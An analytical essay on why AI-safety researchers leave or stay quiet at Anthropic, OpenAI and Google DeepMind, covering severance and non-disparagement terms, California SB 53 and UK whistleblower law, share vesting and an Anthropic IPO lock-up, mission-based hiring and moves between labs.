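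Commenters who defended Anthropic pointed out that template severance letters from law firms and investors routinely contain both a non-disparagement clause and a promise to keep the terms secret. Companies want the secrecy mainly so that the next person they dismiss cannot demand the same payment. The templates make it plausible that Anthropic copied the terms without much thought. They are a weaker defence for keeping the terms for three years, because Anthropic says it wants outsiders to hold it to account. The company made no public statement about the terms until Habryka raised them.

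The terms were nonetheless much milder than OpenAI's. Nanda had no shares to lose. Anthropic paid for an independent lawyer, who negotiated some changes for him. The promise not to disparage also bound Anthropic. He later thought he had undervalued his freedom to speak and had not seriously considered refusing. Vendrov, who had come to doubt Anthropic's plan for making AI safe, left in mid-2023 and has said that nobody offered him such an agreement.

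Once released from the clause, Nanda said he had nothing "too disparaging" to say. He was broadly a fan of Anthropic and had recommended its safety jobs to friends, but he worried that it was too willing to advance AI capabilities and worsen the race. Zarkesh and Coxon made a similar criticism two years later. The clause had covered a real but moderate objection from someone who would have considered returning.

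McCandlish said Anthropic would still honour its own non-disparagement and non-disclosure obligations, for example under mutual agreements, but he did not say who the other parties were. Anthropic released Nanda from his entire clause, but its general promise not to enforce such clauses covered only safety concerns, leaving open whether it would enforce them in other cases.

Anthropic has since written the promise into its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, which sets out how the company will manage catastrophic risks. The July 2026 version says Anthropic will not impose non-disparagement terms that could discourage employees, job candidates or former employees from publicly raising safety concerns. The company may still offer an agreement with a non-disparagement clause, but the clause must allow safety criticism and must not be secret. So someone who takes severance could still promise not to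 criticise, for example, how the company treats its staff.

Nothing in that commitment loosens confidentiality, which is what kept Sharma from sharing his internal documents.

Anthropic also lets staff report possible breaches of the policy, anonymously if they wish. In 2024 these reports went by default to McCandlish, then the executive responsible for the policy, or to Daniela Amodei on the board, who would have had a conflict of interest over any complaint about her brother. Staff can now also choose at least one executive who does not report to the responsible officer, and a board member can receive complaints about that officer. The board gets quarterly updates. But the process only covers failures to follow the policy, so an employee who thinks, as Coxon more or less did, that Anthropic is following its policy and still endangering the world has no breach to report.

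### Google DeepMind's limits on work and publication

DeepMind's best-known contract terms are non-compete clauses, which restrict where people can work but don't limit what they can say. The press reported in April 2025 that DeepMind uses these clauses in Britain to bar departing staff from joining a rival while it keeps paying them. California, where OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters, does not enforce most non-compete clauses.

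A non-compete clause could delay criticism, though it doesn't forbid it. A researcher still drawing a DeepMind salary may prefer to wait until the payments stop before attacking the company. Chughtai waited about two months, but none of his reported statements suggest that this was the reason, and Engels spoke publicly within about three weeks of leaving. The clauses probably had more effect on where people went. They slowed moves from DeepMind to Anthropic, but presumably don't cover moves to an organisation like METR, which doesn't build rival models.

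DeepMind also controls what its current staff publish. The *Financial Times* reported on its tighter publication rules that same month, citing seven current and former scientists, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025). Besides the six-month delay for some papers, researchers often had to convince several staff members that a paper should be published. One researcher could not imagine DeepMind now releasing the papers on the transformer, the design behind almost all current language models, according to an extract in Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025).

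DeepMind's motive for withholding research seems to have been commercial, but some of the withheld work could matter for safety. According to Sherwood News' *Google's DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage*, researchers said that DeepMind had held back papers that showed Google's own models performing worse than others or exposed weaknesses in OpenAI's models. If the company delays a safety researcher's paper showing that a model is easy to misuse, the public loses a warning even though nobody has resigned or signed anything new.

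Frustration over publishing restrictions can also lead researchers to leave. Zeki's researchers told Fortune (2026) that the tighter rules may have weakened one of DeepMind's main attractions for scientists. But a researcher who leaves for that reason may be more concerned about their career than about safety.

Much less is known about DeepMind's confidentiality terms. In June 2024, eleven current and former OpenAI employees and two from DeepMind signed an open letter saying that confidentiality agreements prevented them from voicing their concerns. Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* describes the group's complaints, mostly about OpenAI. The two signatures suggest that some people at DeepMind also felt constrained, but they are little evidence of how strict its terms were. Two years later Turner, a former employee, described months of internal argument over the Pentagon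 contract, including what senior managers had told him, so he evidently judged that he could safely reveal a good deal.

### What the law protects

Most whistleblower law, including the state laws that Sockin and colleagues studied, deals with wrongdoing, so it gives little help to an employee whose company is acting dangerously but lawfully.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, bars developers of the most powerful AI models from using contracts to stop certain employees from reporting a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety that results from a catastrophic risk. It also bars developers from punishing those employees for reporting it. FindLaw's text of the provision lists this danger separately from violations of the state's AI safety rules, so an employee does not have to show that the company has broken any law.

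The danger must be very large. Public.Law's *Labor Code section 1107* defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Examples include a model giving expert help with making a biological weapon or carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight. Most of the harms that worry safety researchers would be large enough to qualify if they happened. The danger must also be specific, which is harder to show. An employee who has seen a model help design a pathogen can show this more easily than one who expects competition to make every company careless.

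The law also covers few people. Its main protections apply to employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of "critical safety incidents", a definition that Tech Policy Press criticises as narrow. Those incidents include deaths or injuries caused by a model that has escaped control. Sharma, who led safeguards research, would probably have qualified, but Coxon, who trained models, probably would not, and it is doubtful that Zarkesh, who worked on infrastructure, would. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* also objects that the law leaves disclosure to this poorly defined group and does not require the company to report such a danger to the state.

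The section covers warnings to the state attorney general, federal authorities, managers, and colleagues with the power to investigate. It does not list journalists or the public, although Tech Policy Press describes the law as protecting employees who warn the public. An employee who posts a warning on X therefore gets no protection from this section, even if the danger is specific and the same warning to the attorney general would have been lawful.

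SB 53 may have more effect inside companies. Large developers must give the employees it covers an anonymous way to report these dangers. According to Greenberg Traurig (2025), a law firm, the company must then send monthly updates to the person who made the report and quarterly summaries to its officers and directors. It must also remind staff of their rights in writing every year. An employee who wins a case can recover legal fees, according to the California Legislature's summary of the law. Turner waited months for an answer that never came. Required monthly updates might have spared him some of that wait, although he was objecting to a military contract, which might not have met the law's definition of danger.

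British law is older and in some ways broader. Part IVA of the Employment Rights Act 1996 protects workers who disclose information that they reasonably believe to be in the public interest and to show one of several kinds of wrong. These include crimes, breaches of legal duty, and actual or likely danger to anyone's health or safety. The Act sets no minimum number of deaths, doesn't restrict protection to safety staff, and voids any contract term that would prevent a protected disclosure. Nanda's clause explicitly exempted such disclosures, so it could not lawfully have stopped him from making one.

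The Act protects workers most readily when they go to their employer or an official regulator. Those who go to the press or the public must meet stricter conditions. Among other things, they must reasonably believe that the information is substantially true, not be acting for personal gain, and behave reasonably in the circumstances. The requirement that a future danger be "likely" is another obstacle. A researcher who puts the chance of catastrophe at 10% has a strong reason to speak but might struggle to show that the danger is likely in the legal sense.

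Whistleblower law on both sides of the Atlantic helps most when someone takes specific evidence to the authorities. It gives much less help to someone who resigns and says publicly that the whole industry is on a dangerous course, which is roughly what most of the 2026 leavers did. They probably relied less on whistleblower law than on having signed nothing that forbade them to speak. SB 53 is therefore unlikely to have caused the rise in public resignations that began a few weeks after it took effect.

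### Whether contracts explain the silence

Contract terms are probably not the main reason for the difference between the companies. Of the three, OpenAI had the harshest known terms, gave them to people who resigned as well as those it dismissed, and threatened the largest sums, yet it had the most public safety resignations. Leike published his criticisms about a week before OpenAI released anyone from its terms.

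OpenAI's papers may still have silenced many of those who accepted them, and the record of who spoke out is consistent with that. Kokotajlo spoke out after refusing to sign. Gretchen Krueger, a policy researcher who announced her resignation on 22 May 2024 and shared Leike's concerns, was not under the agreement either. Saunders was silent in February but was speaking openly by August, after the release, although it isn't clear whether he had signed.

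If OpenAI's contracts did keep departing employees quiet, OpenAI lost even more people over safety than the public record shows. If they silenced half of those who would otherwise have spoken, for example, OpenAI would have had twice as many public safety resignations without them. The gap between OpenAI and Anthropic would then have been wider, so allowing for contracts makes the scarcity at Anthropic harder to explain.

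If contract terms had been silencing many critics, OpenAI's release of former employees from those terms in May 2024 should have led to a burst of criticism. Some criticism followed, but the June letter had only eleven signatories from OpenAI, several of whom still worked there. Even if all eleven had been newly released former employees, they would have been only about 2% of the 500 people who could have signed. Hilton suggested that many people still saw legal risks, disliked controversy or did not want to attack a former employer. Others may have criticised OpenAI in ways that drew less attention.

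Anthropic's clauses could have silenced only a few people. If the company started with about 15 people in early 2021 and grew steadily between its later known headcounts, its staff worked about 450 person-years before June 2024, when it began removing the clauses. At the 10.6% annual departure rate implied by SignalFire's figures, nearly 50 people would have left in that time. If 5% of them left over safety, that is two or three people. If 20% did, which is possible given how many early recruits were worried about AI, that is about ten. The clauses would have bound only those who took severance or had signed one in a contract abroad.

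Silencing even a few critics could still have mattered, because public safety resignations are so rare that two or three more from Anthropic in 2023 would have changed its reputation. But people who had signed the clauses have been free to raise safety concerns since July 2024, and Nanda's mild criticism is the only prominent example of one of them doing so soon afterwards. Public safety resignations at Anthropic also remained scarce for another year and a half, when the clauses can no longer have been the reason.

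Confidentiality agreements are a more plausible constraint, because they apply to people who resign and did not end in 2024. But companies throughout the industry use them, so they can't easily explain why people who left OpenAI spoke out and people who left Anthropic did not. They may have more influence on what former employees say than on whether they speak. Someone can warn of a reckless race without revealing anything confidential, as Coxon did, but needs inside evidence to show that a particular safety test failed or that a manager ignored a warning. Former employees who respect their agreements will therefore tend to make general statements, as Sharma did.

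## Company shares and the cost of leaving

Shares can discourage people from speaking out even if they never signed an agreement to keep quiet. Unvested shares make quitting expensive, so fewer employees should leave. Former employees with vested shares they can't yet sell have a reason not to damage the price, so they should be less likely to criticize the company publicly.

Suppose a recruit receives shares worth $4 million that vest evenly over four years, with a cliff at six months. If she leaves after five months, she gets nothing. If she leaves at six months, she keeps an eighth of the grant, or $500,000, and each further month adds about $83,000. The cliff mostly affects the timing of departures in the first six months, and the rest of the grant gives people a reason to stay for years.

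The proportion of someone's wealth at stake probably matters more than the dollar amount. An early employee with $30 million vested and $10 million unvested gives up 25% of their wealth by leaving, while a recruit with $200,000 in savings and $4 million unvested gives up 95%. Shares should therefore give new staff the strongest financial incentive to stay, and many of Anthropic's staff are new. If its workforce grew at a steady rate up to September 2026, at least 39% of employees had been there for less than six months.

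### Coxon's forfeited grant

Coxon was one of these new employees. Anthropic's cliff is at six months and he left after four, so he lost his whole grant. The size of the grant isn't public. If it vested like the one in the example, he would have kept an eighth of it by staying two more months.

Leaving early made Coxon more believable. Many people suspect that AI companies talk about extinction to make their products sound powerful, and he had insisted in his thread that the warnings were not a marketing stunt. He could tell Axios, "I no longer have anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation", which a researcher with millions of dollars in Anthropic shares could not have said.

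He still owned shares in OpenAI, which presumably made the loss easier to bear. Although they gave him a stake in Anthropic's main rival, his resignation does not look like an attempt to help OpenAI, because he was harsher about OpenAI than about Anthropic and the temporary ban he suggested would have restrained both. His criticism of OpenAI while he owned part of it is evidence against the idea that shareholders keep quiet to protect the share price.

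Coxon's case shows that a researcher can give up a large grant, but not how many others decided to wait. Axios noted that safety staff who resigned earlier, particularly from Google, had left after years of work and presumably after their shares had vested. Sharma and Zarkesh had also passed Anthropic's six-month cliff, though each would have lost any shares that had not yet vested. One would expect this timing if shares delay resignations, but also if people simply take a year or two to lose faith in their employer.

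### The listing and the lock-up

Anthropic's shares did not trade on any exchange until November 2026. Before then, some employees had sold part of their holdings privately to investors, according to *Anthropic Confidentially Files for What Could Be the Largest IPO Ever*, a June 2026 news report. At least some staff could therefore afford to quit before the listing.

Anthropic sold its shares to the public at $83 each, and trading began on Nasdaq on 19 November (Anthropic, 2026). Investors had paid $58.90 a share in the spring (Lichtenberg, *Anthropic's 7 co-founders are each worth $14 billion already*, 2026), so the public price was 41% higher. The shares opened at $111.50 and closed the first day at $97.17, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Listing Turns 5,300 Employees Into Paper Millionaires* (2026). By the next evening they had fallen to $88.30.

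Anthropic was worth $1.5 trillion at the offer price and about $1.76 trillion at the first day's close. By 28 November, Nolan put its value closer to $1 trillion. The fall was probably less steep than those figures suggest. The two higher values imply about 18 billion shares, which presumably includes shares that staff and investors have rights to but don't yet own. Only about 13.4 billion shares existed after the listing, which would value Anthropic at about $1.1 trillion at the offer price.

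Press reports put the average employee's stake at about $44 million. EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s IPO Price Values Employee Equity Pool at $232.5 Billion* (2026) explains the calculation, which multiplies $83 by the 2.8 billion shares covered by outstanding options and restricted stock units (promises to hand over shares once they vest). The figure does not subtract what employees must pay to use their options. A few hundred people with much larger stakes also raise the average. Fore (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO is set to make the average employee worth*, cites an estimate that at least 400 early hires would have $100 million or more. A typical employee, with about nine months at the company, would have vested less than a fifth of a four-year grant.

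Staff also could not sell all their vested shares. Companies that go public usually impose a lock-up, a period when insiders may not sell, to keep heavy selling from depressing the price. Anthropic's lock-up ends in stages, according to the prospectus cited in MarketWatch's *The hidden catch in Anthropic's IPO* (2026).

| Date | Shares that holders may start to sell |
|---|---|
| 19 November 2026 | Up to 315 million, held by current and former staff, consultants, and directors other than the founders |
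| 15 December 2026 | Up to 303 million |
| 5 January 2027 | Up to 303 million |
| 19 January 2027 | Up to 353 million |
| 2 February 2027 | Up to 353 million |
| Second full trading day after the 2026 results | About 1.7 billion |
| Over roughly the following year | The rest, in batches after each set of results |

Staff as a group could sell at most 10% of their locked shares on the first day, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Outlines Early Resale Dates as Selby Warns on AI Market* (2026). Fore reports that employees can sell another 35% after the 2026 results, so the releases between December and early February may be mainly for investors. Staff could then sell 45% of their stock in total at some point in early 2027. The lock-up has no single end date, but the schedule suggests the last shares will be released by around the end of 2027.

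Former employees are under the same restrictions, so someone who left Anthropic in 2024 and kept her shares still loses money if the price falls. This is probably not a strong reason for silence. If she has $20 million in locked shares, a post that lowered the price by 1% would cost her $200,000, but very few posts could move the price of a trillion-dollar company that much. Coxon's thread drew well over 100 million views, but ten weeks later investors paid 41% more for the shares than they had in the spring.

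Former employees of a private company have more to fear from it than those of a public company, because it may be able to block them from selling their shares, as OpenAI threatened to do. Once Anthropic's lock-up ends, its former staff can sell on the open market without the company's help.

### Shares promised to charity

Anthropic's seven founders have each pledged to give away 80% of their shares. Each founder's shares were worth about $19.9 billion at the offer price, according to Fore, so the pledges would total more than $100 billion and leave each founder with about $4 billion. Most of the giving has yet to happen. The founders sold shares worth nearly $2 billion in the listing, about 1.4% of what they owned. According to Lichtenberg, Dario Amodei had put 4.6 million shares, about 2% of his total, into donor-advised funds, which are charitable accounts whose donors recommend grants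 but no longer own the money.

Many employees have also made pledges, and Anthropic matches their gifts. According to one employee's public account, the company gives three dollars for each dollar donated, on up to half of an early employee's shares, and one dollar for each dollar on up to a quarter of a later employee's. That employee had made a legally binding pledge to give half. The terms may differ from person to person.

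The match makes leaving more costly for a generous employee than for a selfish one. Take an early employee with $10 million in unvested shares, half of which he has pledged under the three-for-one match. If he leaves, he loses $5 million himself. Charities lose his other $5 million and, assuming the match covers only shares that vest, another $15 million from Anthropic. Someone who joined Anthropic to do good and would give up his own money without much regret may still find it hard to justify taking $20 million from causes he thinks important, some of which may be in AI safety. The match would then give a reason to stay to the very employees who joined for the mission, including any who have come to doubt it.

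Employees who plan to donate their shares still have a conflict of interest when they judge whether a model is safe, because they want the share price to rise just as much as colleagues who plan to spend the money on themselves. The argument for staying in order to donate is also weaker for someone who expects catastrophe soon, since shares that vest in 2029 can't help a charity if disaster comes in 2028. And if an employee's work speeds up AI, the harm could outweigh the good done by the donations.

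Employees have argued about this in public. One who holds shares wrote that he rarely thinks about their value when he argues for something that would cost Anthropic money, and that his colleagues' opinions influence him far more. A critic answered that people don't notice everything that influences them. A recruit who decided to take shares said he would arrange his life so that he could comfortably afford to leave or to see the shares lose their value. People can check whether they have taken that precaution more easily than they can check their own motives.

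Fore (2026), in *Anthropic’s potential $2 trillion IPO could turn staff into millionaires*, reports Amodei's concern that large sums from shares could make it harder to keep employees who are committed to the mission. Anthropic has begun asking job candidates how they would feel if its shares fell to zero. If Amodei is right, shares could lead more of these committed employees to leave, because they would be rich enough to work on whatever they thought most important.

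### OpenAI and Google shares

Shares poorly explain why OpenAI had more public safety resignations than Anthropic. OpenAI's staff also held very valuable shares in a private company, and until May 2024 those who refused to sign its exit papers risked losing even their vested shares. Kokotajlo was prepared to give up most of his family's wealth. If shares were the main influence on who left and who spoke, OpenAI should have had fewer public resignations than Anthropic. Anthropic's staff may have expected their shares to grow faster, but that prospect would have had to deter them more than the threat of losing vested shares deterred OpenAI's staff.

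The timing of departures at Anthropic doesn't fit well either. Benton, Zarkesh and Coxon all left between the spring funding round and the November listing, when unvested shares were probably worth more than ever and the chance to sell was close. Employees who left in 2024 and 2025 gave up far less wealth, yet public safety resignations were scarcer then. But a rising share price increases both what a leaver forfeits and what she keeps, so it may make leaving easier for someone who has already vested a great deal. That can't apply to Coxon's Anthropic shares, since none had vested, though his OpenAI shares may have had the same effect.

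The explanation is weaker still for DeepMind. Google is a public company, so DeepMind's staff can sell their shares soon after they vest, and a former employee who has sold loses nothing if the price falls. Unvested shares still make it costly to leave, as they do at any large technology company. But locked shares can't explain the silence of people who left DeepMind before 2026, and public safety resignations were rare there too. Shares in other companies may have influenced DeepMind's staff more than Google's shares did. Some left partly to get a stake in Anthropic or OpenAI before those companies listed, and any who were also worried about safety had a reason to avoid a public dispute when they left.

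Shares may still have delayed some resignations at Anthropic. In studies of fraud, firms without a known whistleblower had granted staff more options, which suggests that such an effect is possible. But it doesn't account for the pattern across the three companies.

### What to look for as the lock-up ends

On the day of the listing, Palazzolo's *Will Anthropic’s IPO Lead To An Exodus of Anthropic Employees?* raised the question that many investors were asking. TMTPost's *Cat Wu入职OpenAI，Anthropic上市前突现核心离职潮*, published on 5 November, reports that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had already lost three leading figures in two weeks, including its head of product, Cat Wu, who had joined OpenAI.

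These three people left a product team, and their departures should not count as safety exits without evidence about motive. Wu moved to another company in the race that Coxon and Benton object to. All three left shortly before anyone could sell shares on the stock market. People keep their vested shares when they leave, and former staff could also sell on the first day, so the listing gave nobody with vested shares a reason to wait. An exodus after the listing would come mainly from people who had waited for cash, either because they needed it to live on or because they wanted to see what their shares would sell for.

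Departures will probably rise somewhat whatever staff think about safety, since people who become rich often retire or start companies. At the yearly leaving rate of 10.6% estimated from SignalFire's figures, a company of 5,300 loses about 47 people a month. Suppose that after the 2026 results this rises to 200 a month, and public safety resignations rise in the same proportion, from one a month to about four. That would suggest shares had been keeping worried people in their jobs along with everyone else, and so had reduced public safety resignations. If departures rise that much but hardly anyone mentions safety, shares were mostly keeping people who wanted to do something else.

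Any muting of criticism should show up among people who left Anthropic between 2022 and 2025, because they have no job there to lose. If a number of them start to criticise the company in 2027, soon after selling their shares, holding those shares probably did keep them quiet. This would be easier to judge if critics disclosed whether they still own shares and when they sold. If neither departures nor criticism increases, shares were probably a minor influence on both.

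The test has flaws. The end of the lock-up frees only vested shares, so newer staff will still lose most of their grants if they quit, and Anthropic can give more shares to people it wants to keep. The share price may also change a lot in the meantime. If it falls below the price at which recent recruits' options let them buy shares, those options will be worth little, and leaving will cost them less for reasons unrelated to the lock-up.

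Zarkesh published his letter a week after the listing, when staff and former staff together could have sold at most about a tenth of their locked shares. He had probably vested a substantial number of shares in his almost two years at Anthropic. If he still held most of them, he had a good deal to lose by criticising the company. But someone who was only waiting for the listing to be safely over might have chosen the same week.

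## Hiring for mission and the arrivals from OpenAI

Unvested shares give people a reason to stay whatever they think of their employer. Anthropic has also tried to hire people who would stay because they believe in its mission, and it has hired some who had already lost confidence in OpenAI. Both practices could have reduced safety resignations before 2026.

### The culture interview

Every candidate at Anthropic has a culture interview with an employee nominated for the task, according to people familiar with the process who spoke to Axios. One applicant remembered the interviewer asking how they would feel if Anthropic abandoned its AI ambitions for safety reasons and its stock went to zero. Others remembered a milder question about safety trade-offs that could reduce revenue. Both may be accurate, because a former employee said Anthropic suggests questions to interviewers but doesn't fully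 script them. Interviewers also ask candidates how they handled a moral quandary.

Accounts differ on when this began. Daniela Amodei has said that Anthropic has had a culture interview "since day one". But two former employees told Axios that the stock question was not previously part of it, and posts on the anonymous workplace site Blind suggest that candidates were being asked it in 2025. Most likely, Anthropic has always had the interview and added the question later. If so, the people it hired between 2021 and early 2023, on whom its 80% retention rate is based, probably never had to answer the question, so it can't explain why they stayed.

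It is also unclear how well the interview detects sincere belief. One applicant wrote on Blind that the interviewer didn't seem to like it when they admitted they would be unhappy if the stock went to zero. Other applicants can read that post and prepare a different answer. Some candidates pay thousands of dollars for private coaching or for mock interviews with engineers from leading AI companies.

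Suppose that 60 of every 100 applicants would put safety ahead of their shares, and that 90% of them pass the interview. If half of the other 40 also pass, Anthropic hires 54 sincere people and 20 insincere ones, so 73% of its recruits are sincere. If coaching raises the pass rate of insincere applicants to 80%, the figure falls to 63%, close to the 60% that hiring at random would give. If the prospect of wealth also changes who applies, so that only 30 in 100 are sincere, about a third of recruits are sincere. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate why Dario Amodei might doubt the motives of newer employees even though all of them passed the interview.

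If the interview worked perfectly, it would select people who would accept the loss of all their shares for the sake of safety, and such people would presumably also give up unvested shares by resigning over safety. Coxon, who joined in the spring of 2026 and so presumably had the interview, did that in September. Hiring for mission therefore reduces resignations only while recruits believe that staying serves the mission better.

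### The case for building it anyway

Anthropic's stated aim is a "race to the top", in which it shows that a company can build AI carefully and succeed commercially, so that others have to compete on safety. For a worried employee, the case for staying usually has four steps:

1. Somebody will build very powerful AI soon, whatever Anthropic does.
2. How well this goes depends partly on who is at the frontier when it happens.
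3. Anthropic is more careful than whoever would otherwise take its place.
4. The good it can do at the frontier outweighs the harm it does by speeding up the race.

A person can accept all four and still be terrified of AI, as Benton said many of his former colleagues were.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith explained this reasoning at length before he joined Anthropic. He had spent almost seven years at Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, where he led a team that studied the risks of advanced AI. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, Carlsmith (2025) wrote that he would help design the character of Claude, Anthropic's AI model, and the written principles behind it. He was "not confident" that Anthropic was the best place for him, but thought it plausible enough to try.

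Carlsmith thinks Anthropic probably does more good than harm, because a company at the frontier can do some things better than outsiders can. It can study the most capable models and publish what it finds, set an example for the industry, and give governments credible evidence of danger. He feels worse about the AI industry when he imagines it without Anthropic, but he adds that a fair comparison would have to consider what all of Anthropic's staff might be doing instead. He is wary of any case for Anthropic that relies on the company doing the right thing even when that would cripple its business.

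He also judges the value of his own job separately from that of the company. By default, employees strengthen whatever their organisation is doing, so working for a harmful one is usually harmful. But he thinks some safety researchers do good even at companies he considers worse than Anthropic, so he might be right to work at Anthropic even if he is wrong about the company.

He puts the chance that this technology will destroy humanity's future in double digits and thinks that Anthropic itself could cause or help to cause the disaster. He believes that no company has an adequate plan for building superintelligence safely, and that none should be in a position to impose such a risk on everyone. He does not think that the medical and economic benefits justify the risk at present. The only viable justification he sees for trying to build superintelligence is that someone else may build it instead.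 He would support an enforced global halt until researchers understand much better how to make it safe. He writes that a time may come when Anthropic should drop out of the race on its own, and that he wishes he were more confident that it would.

Much of what Coxon said on leaving Anthropic was therefore already in Carlsmith's explanation for joining it ten months earlier. The risk that AI might kill everyone gives an employee like Carlsmith no new reason to resign, because he took the job with that risk in mind. He would need to conclude that Anthropic is no better than its rivals, or that he could do more good elsewhere. He expects that the second is the more likely reason he would leave. If he left for that reason, outsiders might see it as an ordinary job change.

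Carlsmith also negotiated over what he could say publicly. He needs Anthropic's approval to write publicly about his work there, but can otherwise write freely about AI as long as he makes clear that he speaks for himself. He still expects some informal pressure, and says he would see being unable to write what he wants as a strong reason to leave. A less well-known recruit might find it harder to get such terms, or might not think to ask for them.

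### Is somebody else going to build it?

The first of the four steps is the weakest, because people who act on it help to make it true. While still at OpenAI, Dario Amodei was one of the leaders of the group that built GPT-2 and GPT-3, the language models that led to ChatGPT. Critics in the AI safety community point out that his group had similar reasons for working quickly then: its members expected others to build such models anyway, and thought that a careful team with a lead could make them safe before releasing them. Yet Google, which had invented the underlying design, held back from a comparable effort until ChatGPT appeared. Several members of the group went on to found Anthropic, which gave OpenAI and Google another competitor. On this view, worried researchers have twice sped up a race that they joined because they thought it was inevitable.

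Nobody can know how much later ChatGPT would have come without them. One critic guesses that without OpenAI, such a product would have arrived at least a few years later. The delay could have been shorter, since Google had published the design and other companies could have copied the approach once chips became cheap enough.

Carlsmith considers a related objection, that AI companies are in a prisoner's dilemma, where each does what seems best for itself and all end up worse off. On this view, Anthropic should stop, because that is the policy it wants everyone to follow. He answers that some competitors intend to press ahead whatever anyone else does, so Anthropic's restraint would not lead them to hold back. This is a good reason to doubt that the race would end if Anthropic withdrew, but a weaker reason to think it would not slow down, since one of its leaders would be gone.

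The objection therefore applies most strongly to the people who decide what Anthropic does. A single researcher who resigns in 2026 will hardly change the pace of AI development, and may give up a chance to make one model safer. But if hundreds of worried researchers each reason this way, together they provide much of the skill that keeps Anthropic at the frontier. Carlsmith accepts that safety researchers may already be too concentrated at Anthropic. He worries about groupthink and people becoming less willing to criticise the company, and says he is "mostly just biting the bullet" by adding to the problem.

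Resignations depend on whether employees find the argument convincing, and it withstands bad news about AI unusually well. Evidence that a product is dangerous is a reason to leave most companies, but it can be a reason to stay at Anthropic, because a more dangerous technology would be even worse in careless hands. The argument is more vulnerable to good news about competitors or bad news about Anthropic, and Zarkesh complained that it encourages staff to think badly of competitors.

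### Leike, Schulman and Kingma

People who have worked at OpenAI need less persuading that Anthropic's rivals are worse. The clearest case is Jan Leike, who announced on 28 May 2024 that he was joining Anthropic "to continue the superalignment mission", less than two weeks after he left OpenAI, according to Quartz. His new team would study how people can supervise AI systems whose work they can't fully check, how weaker supervisors can train stronger models, and how AI could do some of the safety research. In *AI companies are competing for talent with more than pay packages*, Lazzaro (2024) wrote that the job sounded almost identical to his old one. She suggested that a company's commitment to safety might become a serious advantage in hiring, at a time when experienced researchers were reportedly getting packages worth as much as $10 million.

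John Schulman, one of OpenAI's co-founders, followed in August 2024. He wrote that he wanted to focus more on AI alignment and return to hands-on technical work, but said that a lack of support for alignment research at OpenAI was not his reason for leaving (Fortune, 2025). About five months later, he left Anthropic for a start-up founded by Mira Murati, OpenAI's former technology chief. Neowin's *OpenAI co-founder John Schulman leaves Anthropic* quotes his farewell, in which he praised Anthropic's "stimulating research environment" and called another opportunity "extremely compelling". He made no complaint about safety at either company.

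Durk Kingma, another OpenAI co-founder, announced on 1 October 2024 that he too was joining Anthropic. In a post quoted by Maginative, he wrote that its approach to developing AI "resonates significantly with my own beliefs". Maginative presented his move as part of a pattern of departures from OpenAI, but he had left in 2018 and gone back to Google, according to Digital Watch's *Former OpenAI leader Durk Kingma joins Anthropic*. His arrival is therefore evidence that Anthropic's values attracted recruits, but it is little evidence of how OpenAI treated its safety staff in 2024.

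Only Leike fits the popular account of a researcher who lost faith in OpenAI's approach to safety and moved to Anthropic for that reason. Schulman gave alignment as a reason for moving but did not criticise OpenAI. He soon left Anthropic, and is the only one of the three known to have done so. Some later arrivals did not come to work on safety. Axios' *OpenAI co-founder Andrej Karpathy joins Anthropic* (2026) reports that Karpathy joined the pretraining team that May, around the time Coxon joined to do the same kind of work.

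### How the moves change the comparison

A move like Leike's affects the count at both companies. It adds a departure at OpenAI, which may be a public safety resignation, and gives Anthropic a worried employee who has already seen the main alternative and judged it worse.

Suppose that OpenAI and Anthropic each start with 20 worried researchers. Six leave OpenAI, four of them for Anthropic, and half of the six explain their reasons publicly. Suppose also that if Anthropic had not existed, two of the four who joined it would have stayed at OpenAI because they had nowhere better to go. OpenAI would then have lost four people, and half of them, two, would have spoken publicly. Anthropic's existence has therefore raised OpenAI's count of public resignations from two to three. Anthropic's own count is still zero, although it now employs 24 worried researchers to OpenAI's 14.

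This would make Anthropic look better than OpenAI even if both companies treated their safety researchers the same way. But the people who moved have shown that they will quit a job when they lose faith in it, which ought to make them more likely than most to quit again. Which tendency is stronger probably depends on whether they can find somewhere better to go.

Moves from OpenAI to Anthropic have had little direct effect on the public record. Leike, Kokotajlo, Krueger and Saunders all left OpenAI in 2024 and voiced concerns, but only Leike is known to have gone to Anthropic. Without his resignation, OpenAI would still have had more public safety resignations than its rivals. If many people moved to Anthropic because of safety concerns, most of them never explained why they moved. Many engineers have gone from OpenAI to Anthropic, and many of them could have moved for that reason, but most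 may have moved for better work or more valuable shares.

### DeepMind's quieter route out

Worried researchers at DeepMind could make the same move. Of the researchers and engineers who left DeepMind in the year to August 2026, 25% went to Anthropic, 21% to Meta and 14% to OpenAI, according to the Zeki figures reported by Nolan. If 200 people left, 50 would have joined Anthropic. If safety was the main reason for one in ten of them, five people would have left over safety while appearing only to change jobs. That would be more than the four named DeepMind employees who publicly cited safety or military work as a reason for leaving in 2026.

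The one-in-ten figure is a guess. Almost as many people went to Meta, which doesn't have Anthropic's reputation for caution, so pay and interesting work must explain much of the movement. That is a reason not to make the figure much higher.

Some worried researchers may also have joined Anthropic instead of DeepMind in the first place. In 2022–23 DeepMind made 49% of the research and engineering hires that Zeki tracked in Europe, the Middle East and Africa. By 2025–26 its share had dropped to 18.6%, and Nolan reports that Anthropic and the French company Mistral gained most from the decline. A London researcher who feared AI and wanted to work on it would once have had few possible employers besides DeepMind. If such people now go straight to Anthropic, DeepMind has fewer employees who might resign over safety.

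Nicholas Carlini's move in March 2025 shows how hard it can be to classify a departure, even when the person explains it. Carlini studies how attackers can make AI models misbehave or leak private data. He joined Google Brain in 2018 and became part of DeepMind when the two merged. In *Career Update* (2025), he wrote that DeepMind's leaders no longer supported the kind of security and privacy research he liked to do. He said that getting papers approved had become considerably harder, and that he had managed to publish only because he was willing to force his way through "regardless of what the rules say".

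Carlini thought researchers should publish their findings about security flaws by default, and should write for other scientists, without promotion or legalistic hedging. He gave colleagues a longer account with suggestions for improving the process. He withheld the specifics in public because he saw no compelling public interest in them, and he praised his immediate managers.

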